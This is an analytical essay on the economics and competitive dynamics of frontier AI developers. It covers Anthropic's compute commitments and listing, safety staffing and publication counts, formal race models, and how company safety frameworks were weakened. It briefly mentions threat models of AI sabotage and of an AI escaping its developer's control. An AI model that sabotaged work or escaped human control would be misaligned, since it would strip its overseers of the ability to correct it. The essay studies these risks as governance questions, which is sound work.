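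Job advertisements also show little difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. About 40% of the open roles at each were in sales and related work, according to a personal newsletter, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*. At Google DeepMind, 36% of the roles were in research and only 6% in sales and related work, because Google does the selling. In a separate count, Epoch AI found 21 roles at OpenAI related to designing its own chips and none at Anthropic, which had no such project at the time. Epoch AI warns that advertisements show where a company is trying to grow, not how many people it already has. Still, they suggest that Anthropic has built a sales force like OpenAI's, while OpenAI has begun to pursue compute as a compute-led developer would.

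### Anthropic's fixed bills and usage-based income

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments rose quickly during the autumn, partly because they included different things. A leaked draft of the prospectus led to reports of $518 billion. The version filed on 26 October left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the individual deals, including some with no fixed price, and got roughly $800 billion. The amendment of 2 November gave $895.4 billion, which excludes another $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

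| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only on default |
| Google | About $121 billion, into 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, into 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
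| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, into 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the $895.4 billion in commitments equals a little over 13 years of revenue. (The October estimate of $800 billion gives about 12.) This ratio assumes no further growth, although revenue had just grown by 47% in three months. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic forecasts $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028, and at that level the commitments would equal less than five years of revenue. The payments due within 12 months are a better guide to the pressure on the company. They total $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic must make them in addition to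 paying salaries and other costs.

Such contracts are risky because the bills are mostly fixed while income depends on use. Observer reports that Anthropic would owe about 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft even if customers didn't use the capacity. Suppose a company rents chips for $60 billion a year and expects to earn $80 billion from them. If sales fall 30% short, it earns $56 billion but still owes $60 billion, so it loses $4 billion instead of making $20 billion. Once the company has rented the chips, serving another customer costs it very little, and idle chips earn nothing. It therefore has reason to cut prices, release the next model sooner, or accept customers and uses it would otherwise have turned away.

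New models are especially important for revenue because customers switch to them quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. It also reports that the company warns its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

For now, Anthropic has more demand than its chips can serve. Hindustan Times reports that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over nine months, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. On those figures, each dollar spent on compute brought in about $1.73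 that quarter, down from $2.08 in the second. The shortage also creates a conflict with safety work, because chips used for safety experiments could otherwise serve waiting customers.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after its first operating profit, of $974 million. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence of whether the company can afford to be careful.

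### What the November listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its initial range. They opened at $111.50 the next day, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, then fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion. Several of the private investors, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so some of their money will probably return to them as payment.

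On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He added that the listing had put the company in a stronger financial position, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The accounts support him on that last point. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding its own proceeds of about $79 billion from the public sale and the private placement gives roughly $237 billion, before anything it has spent since. That is more than three times the compute bill for the coming year, so Anthropic could afford a delay. At the third-quarter rate, it has about $7.8 billion in sales every six weeks. If holding back a model for that long cost it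 a tenth of those sales, it would lose about $780 million, a third of one per cent of its cash. The loss could be greater if customers left for a competitor and stayed there, but a company with this much money can't easily claim that it had to release a model.

The listing also brought new pressures. The founders' voting control protects them from impatient shareholders, but they are large shareholders themselves. The Korea Times puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the shares would cost the seven about $15 billion. Employees could sell some of their holdings from the first day. Amodei has also said he would like the company to borrow at some point, and it would then have to pay interest on time regardless of the founders' views on safety.

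### The compute-led company as a supplier

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. SpaceX then disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*. By October the two companies had raised the monthly payment to about $3.1 billion. The deal's total of $120.5 billion is more than Anthropic has to pay, because it could give notice early in 2027 and leave by the end of May. It would then owe less than $20 billion for December 2026 through May 2027.

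SpaceX also needs the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic provided about two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, and its payments equalled nearly a third of what SpaceX invested in AI data centres that quarter. Sriram describes the AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

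So Anthropic's customers are helping to pay for the expansion of a competitor with a far weaker safety record. SpaceX expects to have about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 and to add 10 more in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. The report also forecasts that SpaceX's total capital spending will rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to $35–40 billion in the fourth. Sriram, however, says the company expects it to stay near its present level.

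Anthropic can argue that SpaceX would otherwise have rented the capacity to someone else. SpaceX told the American financial regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It had an interest in saying so, because it was justifying not publishing the contracts, but the claim is plausible when compute is this scarce. And while the chips run Claude, xAI isn't using them to train a stronger Grok.

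The arrangement gives Musk some power over a competitor. He wrote in May that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", a condition that Fortune (2026) did not find in the press release. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Later that month Musk gave a more ordinary reason for keeping the lease short, saying that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

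After March 2027, he will be able to end the whole deal by giving notice, without alleging any harm. This power is a poor safety check because he would be judging Anthropic while running a company that gains from its difficulties. It is stronger as a commercial threat, although SpaceX would have to replace its largest customer.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI, the product-led company, made the clearest promise of any of these companies to reserve compute for safety. In July 2023 it formed a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

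OpenAI promised less than many readers assumed, because the 20% applied only to the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its compute was growing fast. If the total grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of it. The announcement also didn't specify how the compute would be allocated over the four years. A fifth of that capacity running continuously for four years is four times as much compute as a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the same period, and either could be described as 20%.

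In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the compute, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20%. The sources were anonymous, but Leike had just resigned and written publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its work to other groups.

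OpenAI has never published how much compute the team used, so outsiders can't tell how far short of its promise the company fell. It may have used compute for other safety work, such as making released models refuse dangerous requests, but it had promised compute for research on controlling systems that did not yet exist. Such research is easy to postpone because no customer is waiting for it. Anthropic hasn't broken a promise of this kind because it has never made a comparable numerical one.

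### Counting safety staff

Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's column, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material for people doing safety-related work. Its count included people on temporary fellowships, people who report security faults for a reward, and staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might be working on safety.

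These choices could make the count too high, but missing staff without a public profile would make it too low. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the count was too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said safety was part of every key team's work and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

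Anthropic has a point, because an engineer who builds a filter against biological weapons may work on a product team and never use the word "safety" in a profile. Counting such people would produce a much higher number. But a company that had spread its safety work so thinly that nobody was responsible for it could give the same reply. Companies could settle much of the argument with little effort by publishing how many people spend most of their time on safety and what they do.

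The gap between the estimates for xAI (two or three people) and Anthropic (more than a hundred) is too large to come from the search method alone. The gap between OpenAI's 200 and Anthropic's 119 is much weaker evidence of a difference, because OpenAI was the larger company and both counts could be wrong by dozens. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025 and 5,300 a year later, so 119 people would be between 2% and 6% of its staff, depending on when Glass.ai counted. That share doesn't clearly show that Anthropic's priorities differ from OpenAI's.

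### Counting papers

Published research is easier to track from public sources than staffing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an independent think tank, searched the research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It found 80 papers on making AI systems less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Together, the three companies employed thousands of people and published between two and three such papers a month.

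*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated how safety's share of each company's research had changed over time. Its author collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then had a language model judge from each title how likely the work was to be about safety.

The method is quick and easy to repeat, but the shares it produces depend heavily on how each post is classified. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Titles can also be misleading, since a paper on making a model follow instructions might concern safety, usefulness or both.

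The largest gap in publication counts is the work that companies don't publish. If a developer stops publishing its capabilities research to protect its secrets, safety's share of its papers rises even though it has done no more safety research. A test that leads a company to delay a model may never become a paper. Publication counts therefore measure how much a company contributes to public knowledge about safety, but they are a poor measure of how carefully it treats its own models.

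### Who benefits from the research

Publishing research helps competitors, as with constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit written principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. AI judgments replace people's ratings of which answer is less harmful, but Anthropic still used people to judge which was more helpful.

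A year later, Google reported that it had prepared some of the training data for its first Gemini models with a method "loosely inspired" by constitutional AI, using its own content policies as the principles. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported using constitutional AI for its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback on questions whose answers a program couldn't check. By then, Meta had also trained the safety scoring for Llama 2 partly on human ratings that Anthropic had published.

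Anthropic's Constitutional AI also builds on other developers' work, adapting a way of training models on human preferences that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published together in 2017. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of those researchers.

This makes a company's spending on safety research a bad guide to the safety of its products. Suppose one developer spends $200 million inventing a method and publishes it, and a competitor spends $10 million applying it equally well. The first developer deserves most of the credit for the benefit to the world, but the two companies' chatbots have gained the same protection and are equally safe to use. A safety-led company that publishes its methods will narrow the safety gap between its own products and everyone else's, which it should welcome if it believes its stated purpose.

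A competitor's adoption of a safety method is weak evidence that it has become more cautious. Constitutional AI also saves money, because AI feedback costs far less than paying people to rate answers, and DeepSeek used it mainly to make its model better at open-ended tasks. Competitors have less reason to copy methods that only make a model safer, or that require extra computing power every time someone uses the model.

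Some safety work doesn't transfer from one developer to another. Each developer has to test its own models, monitor its own users and protect its own weights, and repeat this work with every release. Spending on this work would be a better indicator of the risk from a company's products than its whole research budget, but none of the five developers reports it separately. Even if xAI's small team had read everything Anthropic published about training a model, it would still have needed people and time to check whether the training had worked on Grok.

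## Whether competition forces every developer to cut safety

OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power and recruit staff in similar ways, although they state different priorities. One possible explanation is that competition affects a developer's decisions more than its strategy does. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company that cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner pressures its competitors to do the same. A safety-led company would then have to take much the same risks as its competitors or fall behind.

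At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). These remarks are weak evidence that either company would stop, because an executive who supports a pause on the condition that everyone else pauses commits to nothing unless they do.

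### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take, which slow it down. The team that finishes first either succeeds or causes a disaster for everyone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
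| c | A team's capability, or how fast it could go without precautions | 0 to µ, with every value equally likely |
| µ | The highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. | Above 0 |
| s | The safety a team chooses, which is also the probability that its AI works without disaster if it wins | 0 to 1 |
| c − s | A team's score. The highest score wins. | |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning | 0 to 1 |
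| Δ | The lead, or the best team's capability minus the second team's | 0 to µ |

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the other team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so winning is worth no more than that. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long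 as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides and reversing the signs gives Δ ≥ se, or

s ≤ Δ/e

So the most safety the leader can keep is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. The race can also settle at a lower level of safety if the second team cuts its own safety further than it needs to.

With a lead of 0.2, the numbers are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | What the second team expects if it undercuts | What it expects if it lets the leader win |
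|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The leader is equally capable in all three cases and would prefer complete safety in each, but the second team's willingness to gamble limits how safe it can be. This is the clearest statement of the view that a developer's intentions matter little, since a well-meaning leader and a careless one face the same limit.

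### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the maximum capability and n is the number of teams, so the lead shrinks as teams join. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and they rarely win a crowded race.

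Their more surprising result is that knowledge can increase the danger. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider that it might have won anyway, in which case cutting safety adds danger and gains nothing. A team that knows it is slightly behind can calculate how much safety it must give up to win. Disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about capability than when they know only their own or every team's, but which of the latter two cases is more dangerous can change. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know every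 team's. These percentages are on an invented scale, so only the direction of the difference is informative about real developers.

### The three strategies in the model

Armstrong and colleagues wrote before any of today's frontier models existed, so applying their model to the three strategies is a matter of interpretation.

A compute-led company tries to increase its lead. In the model, at an enmity of 1, tripling the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 also triples the level of safety the company can maintain. But compute has diminishing returns, so each additional chip adds less to the lead. A larger lead also improves safety only if the company gives some of it up to take precautions. In the model it always does, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real company with a wide margin can charge more and attract more customers, so it has a reason to keep going at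 full speed.

A safety-led company tries to lower enmity, or to get every team to accept a minimum level of safety. In the model, a shared minimum is very effective. If both teams must keep their safety at 0.6 or higher and the lead is 0.2, the second team can't win unless the leader goes above 0.8. The leader can therefore choose 0.8 even at an enmity of 1, where without the minimum it could choose only 0.2. If the leader alone commits to 0.6, the second team wins with a safety of just under 0.4. The chance of disaster still falls, from 80% to about 60%, but the cautious team loses the race. The race to the top therefore needs competitors to follow. A safety-led company that enters the race also adds a team, which usually makes the race more dangerous.

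Each time a product-led company releases an AI system, its competitors learn how capable its technology is. Releases therefore move the race towards full information, where every team knows the others' capabilities. In the race model, this raises the danger when enmity between teams is high. But the race model can't be used to assess the main argument for early release, that people learn from each system, because its teams build only one AI and nobody learns anything along the way.

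### Which kinds of safety sell

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. To relax this assumption, let a team's score be c − ks, where k is the speed lost for each unit of safety. The leader's safety level is then Δ/(ke), by the same derivation, so halving k doubles it. If customers value safety enough that precautions don't hurt a developer's chances of winning, or even improve them, k is zero or negative, and the conflict between safety and winning disappears.

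Competition can encourage safety when customers want it. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed. Businesses that buy AI models also have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that won't reveal clients' data or obey instructions hidden in an email. A writer for the Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that competition can produce well-aligned AI if customers understand the risks of each product, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are helping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition doesn't always reduce safety.

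This objection is convincing for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for rare disasters, which customers can't check for and which would mostly harm other people. A bank that paid extra for a model less likely to escape human control would get only a tiny share of the benefit. Competition could therefore make models more reliable in everyday work while developers cut the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

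Insurance might give developers a financial reason to care about safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry it, so that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggested that developers could jointly own an insurer and police one another through it. Each developer would then lose money from the others' accidents.

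The insurance proposal rests partly on the claim that competition is already driving a race to the bottom. The evidence for this claim includes the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The closure fits the claim, but managers who cared more about products than safety might have closed the team even without competitors.

### What cheaper chips do to the price of caution

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of compute affects safety. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

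p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and for safety. An s of 3 therefore means a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with it. The most important number is θ, the "safety tax". When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

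If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety, s, change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). In one example, Jensen and colleagues set α = β = 0.5. Doubling both kinds of spending then lowers the odds of safety by about 16% if θ = 1.5 and raises them by about 19% if θ = 0.5. They found that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A chip shortage can therefore help or harm safety, depending on whether safety work keeps up with capability.

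They also found that very cheap compute for a single developer can make a disaster almost impossible. The others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can be careful without risking its lead. This supports the compute-led strategy but, as Jensen and colleagues point out, only if the leader gains nothing from performance beyond winning.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often made the outcome more dangerous, because the competitors cut corners to keep up. The subsidy helped more reliably when the difference in caution was very large and only the winner could cause a disaster. Whether investors improve safety by supporting Anthropic because they think it is more careful may therefore depend on how much more careful it is. The staff counts suggest a large difference from xAI but not a clear one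 from OpenAI. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many chosen values but did not prove these results in general, and they note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

### How safer technology can invite more risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more capable firm is above it. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls as its competitor's grows. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

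If exceeding the threshold carries little danger, firms can't sustain pacing. If the danger is high, they can, and racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both pacing and racing are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If the risk above the threshold is constant, and profit and safety progress take the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5 per unit of time, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. A new safety method that cut the risk from 1.2 to 0.4 would make each moment above the threshold a third as dangerous, but it would also remove the firms' reason for restraint. If they then raced forever, a disaster would eventually be certain, whereas firms that paced themselves at the higher risk would have avoided one.

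Safety research that makes the threshold rise faster has the opposite effect in the same model. It favours pacing, because a firm then gains less by racing. The danger comes from research that only makes recklessness less damaging, such as a better way of containing an AI system that nobody understands. A developer can still make the world safer with such research if it keeps its speed unchanged, but in the model it has a reason to speed up.

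Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to beat one another, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds that faster detection sometimes makes matters worse, because firms that trust each other only moderately may each wait to see the other stop first. Public releases could therefore help competitors slow down together, but only if developers don't keep much stronger models for internal use.

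### Races with no single winner

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team wins, but no release has yet ended the competition among frontier developers. Customers switch quickly to newer AI models, so any one victory brings a smaller reward, but a developer also has to keep releasing models to keep its customers.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines a case in which two firms can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing early gives a firm a larger market share and reveals whether the technology is safe. If the advantage of being first is large, the firms may release too soon. If private testing is unreliable and the two systems are similar, a firm may instead wait to learn from its competitor's release. Competition can then lead to fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' joint profit.

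As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is very high, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users, but not for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

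### Whether one developer can slow the others

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does. Racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race, so a participant that considers these effects may do better by holding back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they continue because a firm that left the race would still suffer from a competitor's disaster. In the model, one firm can slow its competitors by making a believable commitment to caution.

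*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common limit on research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It models three developers during the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when the developers race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the limit, the others slow down partly, and the risk falls by much less.

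Gan also tested a rule that made every developer devote 25% of its compute to safety but did not limit its speed. The chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. He argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has the same weakness, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. The model can therefore show how a race would work if competition were this strong, but not whether it is. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since competitors also respond to one firm's restraint in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

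### How people behave in a race

Huo (2026) reports in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers who spoke to NPR in September 2026 thought the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. They may know the industry well, but they can't observe how those companies would have behaved without competitors.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people into an artificial race, where each player chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least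 five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. People made unsafe choices about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% to 90% higher after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. This pattern was less stable, because in one version of the analysis the effect of being ahead could have been due to chance.

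The experiment supports the idea that people copy a competitor's risk-taking, but the researchers found this only after their original hypotheses had failed. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely without one. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would also harm competitors and the public. The volunteers were also playing for small sums and, unlike developers, had no board, regulator or reputation to consider.

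### What would separate the race model from its critics

The best way to test whether competition forces developers to cut safety would be to study an unexpected release that closed the gap between two developers shortly before one of them planned to launch a model. An observer would need that developer's list of planned safety tests from before the unexpected release, and a record of which tests it completed and which failures it fixed.

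| What happens after the surprise | Which view it supports |
|---|---|
| Developers with all three strategies drop similar tests | The race matters more than the strategy |
| Compute-led and product-led developers drop tests, but safety-led ones don't | Strategy matters even under pressure |
| No developer drops tests, and business customers leave those with poor safety records | Safety sells |

To help show whether competition leads developers to cut safety testing, embedded evaluators could record a developer's testing plans before a launch and report any changes afterwards. Developers rarely publish these plans themselves. The evaluators would need to follow more than one launch, since a developer might drop a test for technical reasons. The time spent on testing would be a poor measure, because developers can use AI to test faster without testing less.

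In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their most capable models, although no binding rule made their competitors do the same. These pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model. But each company may have expected others to slow down after the year's incidents, and neither pause was long enough to show what a developer would do once it was clearly losing. Some safety frameworks also contain clauses that depend on what competitors do, which fits the race model better than the pauses do.

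The opposite case, in which a developer's lead suddenly grows, would be just as informative. The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that the developer will take more precautions. If it speeds up instead, the model is too optimistic about leaders, and the main safety argument for the compute-led strategy fails.

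## Whether safety commitments hold when they become costly

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a small lead gives up precautions that it would keep with a larger one. Developers wrote safety frameworks partly to resist that temptation, by deciding in advance what they would do if a model became dangerous. These commitments were easy to keep in 2023, when no model came near the frameworks' thresholds. By 2026 the strongest models had reached some of those thresholds, and keeping a commitment could mean losing sales or a lead over a competitor.

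### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's entries in the table come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The entries for the other three developers follow the versions of their policies that METR compared in December 2025.

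| Developer | Thresholds | Required response | Who decides | Who can overrule | Outside review | Dependence on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Keep present protections against known weapons, and publish reports weighing risks against benefits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve a case that relies heavily on the risks competitors pose | Compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a model that automates AI research, or if the trust asks | Promises to delay depend on its lead or on competitors' safeguards |
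| OpenAI | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Board | When OpenAI considers it necessary and feasible | May lower safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for misuse, automated research and misalignment | Safeguards, and a review of the case for safety | Internal governance councils | No independent body named | No compulsory audit | May depend on others adopting similar rules |
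| Meta | Moderate, high and critical, by how far a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | No release at high, and no further development at critical if the risk remains | Senior managers | No independent body named | Outside experts advise on threats | Indirect, through the word "uniquely" |
| xAI | Benchmark scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Staff responsible for each risk | No independent body named | No compulsory audit | No explicit clause |

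Under all five frameworks, the company's own managers or directors decide, and no outside reviewer can stop a release. If a competitor has already released a model that can help with an attack, the wording of Meta's framework would also allow Meta to argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters most, because the company's compulsory outside review and its promises to delay both depend on it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Suppose that developers' compute and efficiency each normally triple every year, so that their effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In July Anthropic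 clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. So AI could do a large part of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. A developer that finds a promise too burdensome therefore has a legal incentive to rewrite it rather than break it.

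### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

The promise to pause in Anthropic's first policy covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which didn't depend on what competitors did.

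Anthropic had already weakened smaller promises. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which group its safeguards, before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 rule in October 2024 and had since defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Obsolete objected that the policy still lacked the warning tests Anthropic had promised. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its third-level security standard. It argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it.

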